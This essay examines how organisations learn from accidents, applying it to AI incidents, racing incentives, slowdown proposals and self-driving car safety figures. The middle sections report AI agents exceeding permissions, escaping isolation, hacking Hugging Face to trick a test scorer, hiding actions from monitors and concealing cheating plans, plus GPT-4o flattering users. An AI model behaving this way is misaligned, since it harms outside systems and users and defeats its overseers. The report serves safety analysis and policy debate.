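The space shuttle Columbia broke up because a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 shuttle flights for which they had pictures. Three months before Columbia's last launch, foam from the same part of the tank had hit another shuttle's booster rocket. NASA kept flying because the foam had never destroyed a shuttle.

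Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this way of thinking in 2008. They asked students, NASA staff and others to judge the manager of a fictional space mission. The manager made the same doubtful decisions in every version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed. In later experiments about hurricanes, the effect of a near miss depended on how it was described. People who heard only that a house had come through earlier storms undamaged were less willing to pay for protection, but those who also heard how close a storm had come to doing serious harm were more willing.

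AI developers have near misses all the time, whenever a model under test tries something forbidden and a safeguard stops it. Staff who record only that the safeguard worked, and not that the model tried to get out, will probably worry less than they should. Cooke (2003) points out in *Learning from Incidents* that people had also failed to deal with warning signals from earlier incidents before the loss of the shuttle Challenger.

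### Perrow and the high-reliability reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better investigation could prevent accidents in every industry. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he described two properties that make a system dangerous. A system is *interactively complex* if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers didn't foresee and its operators can't see. It is *tightly coupled* if one failure leads to another before anyone can step in. In a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into an accident that nobody predicted. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare.

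His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Other readings also misled the operators, and they cut back the emergency cooling water. Part of the reactor core melted.

Accidents like this are hard to learn from because the same combination of failures will probably never happen again. Repairing each failed part prevents a repeat but may do little to prevent the next accident, and a new alarm is one more part that can interact with the others. Investigators also tend to blame the operator, and a company that has dismissed the operator may assume it has solved the problem. Drawing on Perrow and the political scientist Scott Sagan, Haunschild and Sullivan add that inquiries in complex organisations may protect powerful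 people instead of finding the cause.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations run such systems for years with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. These *high-reliability organisations* trained constantly, duplicated important checks, and in an emergency let the person who knew most take charge, whatever their rank. They also rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes. In one story from a carrier, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found the tool, and the sailor received a commendation the next day.

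But a clean record can be partly luck. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined the American nuclear weapons system, which seemed to be a model of reliability, and found a long list of near-accidents. Cooke tries to reconcile the two theories by arguing that even if some accidents are bound to happen, an organisation that keeps learning from small incidents can have fewer large ones.

AI developers will find the carriers hard to imitate. A carrier's crew practises the same operations every day on equipment that changes slowly, while a developer that replaces its model every few months gives its staff little time to learn how the current one fails. Groups of AI agents also have both of Perrow's properties, since they can affect each other in ways nobody planned and act faster than people can intervene.

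### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users met most of the five conditions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful individually. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery. Its staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured it.

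The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed its instructions that night. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The fault was easy to notice because a user could see it in a single conversation, and 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that some users said the model had supported outright delusions.

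OpenAI also shared what it had learned. The programmer Simon Willison called its first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service failure (Willison, 2025). Any developer could learn from the second explanation that training on users' approval may encourage flattery.

OpenAI promised to test for flattery, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also said it would block a release over behavioural problems even if the measurements looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. The company will probably keep testing for flattery, because the test takes little work to run, but the promise about testers' impressions will be harder to keep when a profitable release is waiting. Although most users came to no harm, OpenAI's account gives no estimate of how many people acted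 on the model's bad advice before the company withdrew the model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack went much worse, mainly because nobody at OpenAI acted on the early signs. The sequence below comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

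| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity caused an outage; OpenAI made repairs and resumed its tests, and the agents restored their message board |
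| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reached its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI investigated and found that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack |

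Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack before the company whose agents were carrying it out. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected it with a system that uses language models to pick out real threats among security alerts. Its staff then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards against misuse in leading commercial models blocked some of their requests because the material contained real attack commands, so they used an open model on their own computers.

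The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, Axios reported. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

The second condition failed because OpenAI was not using its existing monitoring software on these evaluations. The software reads a model's written reasoning and looks for misbehaviour. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

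To find the cause, OpenAI brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. The groups told Forlini that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers to their test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had got by cheating. Many news reports had said instead that the agents were trying to steal the answers. A developer that believed those reports might have hidden the answers better without addressing the agents' motive.

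OpenAI found that the attack could not have raised the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they got their answers. It also found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Some earlier training had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in unintended ways. OpenAI now rewards models for stopping when they recognise that a task is impossible.

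OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings in May and June. Forlini notes that this account leaves out the instructions OpenAI gave the agents.

OpenAI made large changes anyway. It isolated its test systems more strictly and paused part of its training. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in this kind of training or in evaluations. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

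The lessons also spread, and incidents that people had not noticed came to light. In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

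### Did the lesson last?

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* reports that, shortly before the pause, it also emerged that agents collecting data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks.

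OpenAI clearly had not learned how to keep its models isolated. It announced stronger isolation in August, and a model got past it within weeks. It seems to have learned more about when to stop. In July the agents attacked another company for days before OpenAI knew, but in September OpenAI paused training over an escape that, by its own account, did far less damage.

Perrow's theory helps to explain the difference. OpenAI's repairs in early July closed one route, and within days the agents found others. Before resuming training on 1 October, the company set teams of agents to attack its new defences. The agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used, and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily take while hiding from its monitors. Finding such weaknesses in an exercise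 is much better than finding them in an accident, but nobody can show that an exercise has found them all. Monitoring and a readiness to stop can still limit the damage from a route that nobody has thought of.

On 22 October METR and Redwood said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, disabling the protection that seemed to be working. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

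### Would a warning shot help?

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. A *warning shot* is a harmful but survivable event that reveals a larger danger in time to act on it. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe hope for a warning shot, because they expect a moderate accident to persuade companies and governments to be careful before a fatal one happens.

Accidents have sometimes led governments to act. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard, and two years later Congress created a federal agency to control air traffic. Many people had died, the cause was simple, and experts already knew what they wanted the government to do.

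In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect inaction. He described an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Three quarters of those who sat alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm works partly by making it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky was writing about signs that very capable AI is near, but the argument also applies to accidents that people can interpret in more than one way.

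The attack on Hugging Face drew some response, although people could easily play it down. It killed nobody, and it came from a hacking test that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI still changed its procedures, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and calls for the whole industry to slow down followed within months.

An accident can also provoke the wrong action. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the next year as a result. After the Three Mile Island accident, reactor operators sensibly founded an institute to share lessons and inspect one another's plants. But the accident also helped turn the country against nuclear power, and air pollution from the coal plants that ran instead has very probably killed more people than the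 accident did.

Lawmakers could make a similar mistake about the July attack by forbidding companies to test how well their models can hack. The danger would remain, but fewer people would know about it. Developers can make this kind of mistake too. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. A developer that reacts to an accident this way could lose its best means of noticing the next one.

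A bigger accident gets more attention, but also puts more pressure on people to act before they understand it. Governments could reduce this pressure by deciding on a response in advance. For example, a regulator could announce that any model that breaks into an outside system must stay switched off until independent investigators have found out why. Nobody would then need to argue about how alarming a particular break-in was. But such a rule gives companies a reason not to look for break-ins. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI regulator could likewise be more lenient with companies that report an accident early, and punish those that hide one.

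## What changes when rivals do not slow down

A developer that learns from an accident and slows down can't make its rivals do the same. Suppose two companies have equally strong models with the same hidden danger. If one waits three months to study the danger and the other releases at once, the careful company loses customers and the public faces much the same risk as before. The careful company bears all the losses from waiting, while everyone shares any safety it gains. A country that restrains its own companies faces the same problem with other countries.

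It doesn't follow that rivals must race. A disaster could ruin the companies too, which gives even selfish ones a reason to hold back.

### When two selfish firms slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when that reason is strong enough. In their model, each of two firms chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as it can go). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety, meaning how well researchers and institutions can control AI systems, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

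There is no risk while the more capable firm's capability is no higher than the level of safety. Once its capability exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever, and the risk may grow with the gap. A pause doesn't remove this risk immediately, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

Before any disaster, a firm's profit is

e^(αA − βB)

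where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. A firm moving at full speed raises its own profit at the rate α and lowers its rival's at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain if both advance.

In the simplest case, the yearly risk λ is the same at any level above safety. If both firms keep exactly to the speed of safety, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) and they run no risk. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β until a disaster ends them. Slowing down together therefore pays when

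λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival keeps taking its customers. A leader whose rival will never slow down loses growth of (1 − g)α, so it holds back only when

λ > (1 − g)α

Between these two thresholds, both firms racing and both firms slowing down are equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing course on its own. The table gives the thresholds for illustrative rates, with α at 40% a year and β at 30%.

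| Speed of safety, compared with a firm at full speed | Both firms race | Either outcome can last | A leader slows down even if its rival won't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | risk below 5% a year | 5% to 20% | above 20% |
| 80% | below 2% | 2% to 8% | above 8% |
| 95% | below 0.5% | 0.5% to 2% | above 2% |

If the risk grows with the gap, the same thresholds apply to an "effective" risk, the constant one that would make racing equally profitable.

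In the middle range, both firms would earn more if both slowed down, but neither can achieve this alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival never slows. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. A firm that cares only about profit won't accept even this small loss, but it would slow down if it expected its rival to do the same.

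The two firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so the pace that suits them may not be safe enough for the rest of the world. In the first row of the table, they race at a 3% annual risk of disaster, which would be appalling if the disaster killed everyone.

If competition becomes fiercer and β rises to 39%, the firms mostly take customers from each other and gain little by racing together. The first threshold in the top row therefore falls from 5% to 0.5%, while the second stays at 20%. An agreement becomes more attractive to the firms, but slowing down alone is no more attractive than before.

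### Why an early start and visible progress help

An agreement is harder to reach once the firms are far ahead of safety. In the first row of the table, the yearly risk is 10% and profits are discounted at 20% a year. If both firms are more than about 1.2 years of full-speed work beyond the safe level, they would have to pause for 2.3 years while safety caught up, and they would earn more by racing on. The same firms would have slowed down willingly if they had started at the safe level.

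Secrecy makes breaking an agreement more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's progress only when a model is released, a fixed time after it is developed. A firm that breaks an agreement then gains a head start before its rival can respond. With the same figures, an agreement can hold with a delay of up to a little over two years if the risk is 10% a year, but only about five months if the risk is 6%. Long internal use of unreleased models therefore makes it harder for rivals to trust each other to keep an agreement.

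The model is simpler than the real industry, which has more than two frontier developers who disagree about the risk. A firm that estimates the risk at 1% will race against one that estimates it at 10%. Safety also advances at a fixed speed in the model, whereas real researchers learn about safety partly by studying strong models, and companies can move staff and computers into that work.

### What companies did on their own in 2026

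In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Fudenberg and Koh would expect this of a firm that puts the risk below the second threshold, but one would also expect it of a firm that had decided its promise required it to give up too much.

The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July addressed the other half of the problem by asking for tools to help firms slow down together. In the middle range of the model, such tools could be enough, because the firms already want to slow down and lack only confidence that their rivals will too.

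OpenAI paused alone twice, for two weeks in August and 11 days in September, both times after its agents had got past their restrictions. The second pause covered reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the company's own use of its frontier models. OpenAI told The Tribune that this pause ended on 1 October, after it had made repairs and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down models. It didn't announce that the pause was over until 23 October, according to The Straits Times. A rival that had also paused could have stayed paused for those three weeks without knowing that OpenAI was training again.

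OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra had little effect on the frontier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that, besides its unauthorised behaviour, the model wasn't good enough at telling users what kind of work it had done. About seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's frontier model for the hardest projects.

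The new model was more capable, but in one respect more worrying. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded by widening its monitoring and tightening its filters. On one test of agents' work, the model scored 5.5% better than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at a twentieth of the cost. OpenAI was right to withhold a model that exceeded its authority, but customers had a more capable one before autumn ended.

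### Amodei's September plan

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and agents had gone far beyond their task in the attack on Hugging Face. He warned that within six to 12 months, stronger agents with bad aims might take lasting control of large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

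The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the co-founder's plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access, like its employees have, to check whether it follows its stated practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

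Anthropic could take only the first step alone. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, and agreeing to develop models more slowly looks much like that. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needs to pace the development of frontier models.

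### The delay of 30 November

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic plans to delay pretraining by at least six weeks and use the time to protect the next model's weights better and improve its alignment (how well its aims match what its developers intend). Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that Anthropic also moved some staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and that another 100 will follow.

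Much else continues. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, and its researchers can still use existing models to develop better ones. They must wait 14 days before using a new model for that work, but the wait doesn't apply to safety research.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that he compares this wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The comparison makes sense because a fixed wait matters more as development gets faster. If a company needs six months to produce each new model, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about 8% longer. If AI systems could build their own successors in two weeks, the same wait would double the cycle. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year,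 however fast the systems worked.

The wait limits only work that depends on the newest model. During the wait, a company could use the previous model to improve the next one. If the previous and newest models are similar in strength, a 14-day gap between them would slow the company very little.

### Five principles for a law

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises what Amodei wants a law to contain:

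1. risk assessments before training and internal use;
2. independent safety tests, with government power to block a model that fails;
3. outside evaluators inside the companies;
4. the wait of 60 to 90 days;
5. safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further.

Only the last two directly limit the pace. The first three would let outsiders find out whether a company is obeying the limits and whether the limits are strict enough.

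Amodei thinks a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He would also keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they complied with the law. thezvi agrees on both points but doubts that the first two principles would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. A company can easily write a risk report that technically complies with the law, and frontier developers already arrange outside tests.

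Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a law. However, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a cool response from the White House. The president could veto a bill.

OpenAI published its own essay on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and setting shared safety standards that tighten as models improve. They also defended competition, which in OpenAI's view gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Amodei mainly wants to limit how fast models improve, rather than how far ahead of people they get. A speed limit is easier to introduce, because inspectors can count days more easily than they can compare a machine's abilities with a person's.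 But models could still eventually pass any level of capability under it.

### Objections to slowing down

Companies do hold back faulty models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. They have good reason to when a fault would annoy customers or expose them to lawsuits. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His argument is much weaker for a danger that falls mainly on other people, or one that a company would face anyway because of its rivals.

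According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that whoever wins AI wins. If the first country to build much stronger AI gained a lasting advantage over all the others, a country could lose a great deal by delaying even briefly. But the first country would also have to control the AI it built. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends the profits of both the leader and the follower, so being ahead does not protect the leader.

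Amodei accepts the concern that China would catch up if American companies slowed down. He says American frontier companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only American companies took the extra year or two he wants for safety research, they could lose their whole lead. He hopes to avoid this by restricting China's access to advanced chips, protecting models against theft, and preventing unauthorised copying of their abilities.

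Catching up with a leader is easier than overtaking one, because a follower can study the leader's products and avoid its mistakes only until it is in front. thezvi doubts that Chinese companies would push the frontier much further if they took the lead, and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says. If thezvi is right, a slowdown would end America's lead but would still slow the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh think their model may apply to the two countries. In its cooperative outcome, the leader waits while the follower catches up, which is unlikely to reassure an American government.

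Xi Jinping called Amodei's September proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. That charge is easy to make when a request for cooperation comes with tighter export controls. The controls may still be necessary if China refuses to cooperate, but they would be more useful in negotiations if America offered to relax them in return for inspections.

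**A slowdown protects the leaders' profits.** Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the firms with the most lawyers would write any rules for frontier developers and shut out newcomers. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions the timing of Anthropic's essay, which appeared 11 days after the company's shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay appeared, but a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. The company's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

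The prospectus also shows that the delay wasn't invented for the essay, since a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal penalties. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. Such a sacrifice doesn't prove that a company is sincere, and a slowdown can be genuine even if it is profitable. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, slowing down is both safer and more profitable for the two firms.

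A more useful test of whether a proposed rule is self-serving is whom it would hold back. Making everyone stop at today's level would freeze the current ranking, which would suit the leaders. A wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier lets smaller companies catch up, while expensive paperwork for every developer would make catching up harder. By this test, the 60-to-90-day wait is the least self-serving of Amodei's proposals, as long as the law exempts developers well behind the frontier.

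Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that the slowdown is far too small. He compares AI development to driving fast through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop. He supposes that after AI systems start to improve themselves, six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. His complaint is therefore much stronger against what Anthropic has done than against the law it proposes. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control, which no length of wait would achieve.

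### What a joint slowdown would need

Before rivals can slow down together, they have to agree on what to measure. They could limit the computing power used in training, the time between generations, or the abilities a model may have before its developer proves that certain safeguards work. Computing power is the easiest to count, but better methods can produce a stronger model from the same amount. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. That would allow comparisons between developers, but later training can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. An agreement would probably need several measures, so that companies couldn't stay within one limit while advancing quickly on something it doesn't cover.

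Outsiders then need to be able to check whether a company has delayed training. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Companies could solve part of this problem by giving evaluators their training schedules in advance. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. thezvi says the companies have not given evaluators everything that employee-like access implies, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

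Some checks are possible without access to anyone's secrets. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, collects evidence that inspectors can detect large amounts of computing power, that monitors on chips could verify limits on big training runs, and that cloud providers can distinguish training a model from running it. Distinguishing safety research from research that makes models more capable is much harder, and some work does both. This difficulty weakens Anthropic's 14-day rule, because the company itself decides which work counts as safety research and is exempt.

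The parties must also agree on when to resume. OpenAI's September pause ended when the company judged its own repairs good enough, and Anthropic's delay will end the same way. That is reasonable for one company acting alone, but in a joint slowdown each company would have to trust the others' judgment. They could instead name a test and an outside body to run it. For example, the test could require that independent attackers try for 30 days to get an agent out of its isolated environment and fail. The parties should also agree on what happens if nobody passes. Otherwise the pause could become permanent by default, or collapse when the first company loses patience.

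Finally, the parties need a response to cheating. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's equilibria, both firms race forever after any breach. This threat works because each firm can see exactly what the other has done. Real inspectors make mistakes, and under this rule a false alarm would destroy the agreement. A milder response, such as letting the other companies take one extra step of the same size, would deter small breaches and preserve the agreement.

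### Slowing the frontier or slowing adoption

A government worried about chatbots in schools can restrict them there without delaying any new model. It can protect its own pupils this way even if other countries don't do the same, though the pupils may miss some benefits. But slow adoption doesn't protect against a danger that begins inside a developer's laboratory.

Slowing adoption can even speed up the development of frontier models. A company can use the same computers to serve customers or to do research, so serving fewer customers leaves it more computing power to develop the next model. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". A pause in releases therefore slows frontier development only if the company doesn't use the spare capacity to make stronger models.

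Gan compares the two ways of finding more computing power for safety research. In his example, a developer uses 50% of its capacity to make models more capable, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. If it takes the extra capacity from customers, they get less service but the frontier advances as fast as before. If it takes the capacity from research, the frontier slows, but less than proportionally. Progress in his model depends on the square root of computing power, so halving the research share leaves 71% of the original speed.

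Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Customers could lower it to 51% by giving up the equivalent of about two months of service, mostly early on, when safety knowledge has the longest time to be useful. Cutting capability research as well would lower it by less than one further percentage point. These are scenario results, not forecasts, and they change with the developer's accounts. In one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of spending on computing power is for uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, customers lose less for the same gain in safety if the computing power comes from capability research, so the company should cut that research before it cuts service.

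## A worked case in self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a useful test of these questions because officials and insurers have long counted the harm that driving does. A developer can compare its cars with human drivers mile for mile, whereas nobody has a similar count of the harm people do by giving each other bad advice.

A *driverless* car does all the driving in certain areas and conditions. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis. A *supervised* system, such as the one Tesla sells to car owners, steers and brakes while a person watches the road and stays ready to take over.

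### Undoing a mistake

A company that runs its own driverless cars can take them all out of service within hours, though it can't undo a death on the road. In November 2026 Waymo took its cars off all American freeways, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Its passengers could still go by ordinary streets or take another taxi. A company that can withdraw its cars this easily keeps most of the option value of waiting.

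Waymo's cars all run the same software. When a fire cut the power in San Francisco in December 2025, they stalled at dead traffic lights. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reported that the cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes and that people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. With a hundred times as many driverless cars, the same fault could have blocked the whole city.

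### How far a car must drive to prove itself

In 2016 two researchers at RAND, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse only after they have driven this far without a death:

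3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer, because chance variation easily hides a small difference. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the cars' true rate, the distance is

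n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

where the two numbers in the bracket set the confidence at 95% and the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the distance.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show the cars are no worse, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
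| Miles to show the cars are 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulations, pilot studies, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. In the table, injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so developers could use injury rates as an earlier measure of safety. But a car that avoids minor collisions could still have a rare and deadly fault.

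By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and it must have passed 275 million within weeks. That distance would be enough for RAND's test only if there had been no deaths, and in 2025 there were at least two fatal crashes in which somebody else ran into a Waymo car. These deaths count because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of who is to blame, and with two deaths the test requires about 580 million miles. The human rate also includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven very little.

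Waymo also keeps changing its cars. In the online discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Lorenzo Strigini points out that RAND's calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. Strictly, the evidence would have to start again from zero with each new version of the software. In practice most of the experience probably carries over, but nobody can say how much.

### What the crash records show so far

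The most independent figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even scrapes that most drivers would never report to the police, so the researchers read all the companies' reports, covering 736 crashes, and kept the 22% that a reasonable person might have reported. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which runs to June 2026.

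| Crashes per million miles | Source | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| With an injury | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| With an injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| With a serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The two sources agree closely on the reduction in injuries but use very different human baselines. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo multiplies the police figures by about 1.5 to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It also gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, which is sensible but makes the baseline depend heavily on the company's choice of method. In San Francisco, the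 cars had 76% fewer injury crashes on the IIHS figures and 90% fewer on Waymo's, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

Both baselines include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that does better than either baseline may still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, which left fewer people to injure. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its cars crashed about as often as human drivers did.

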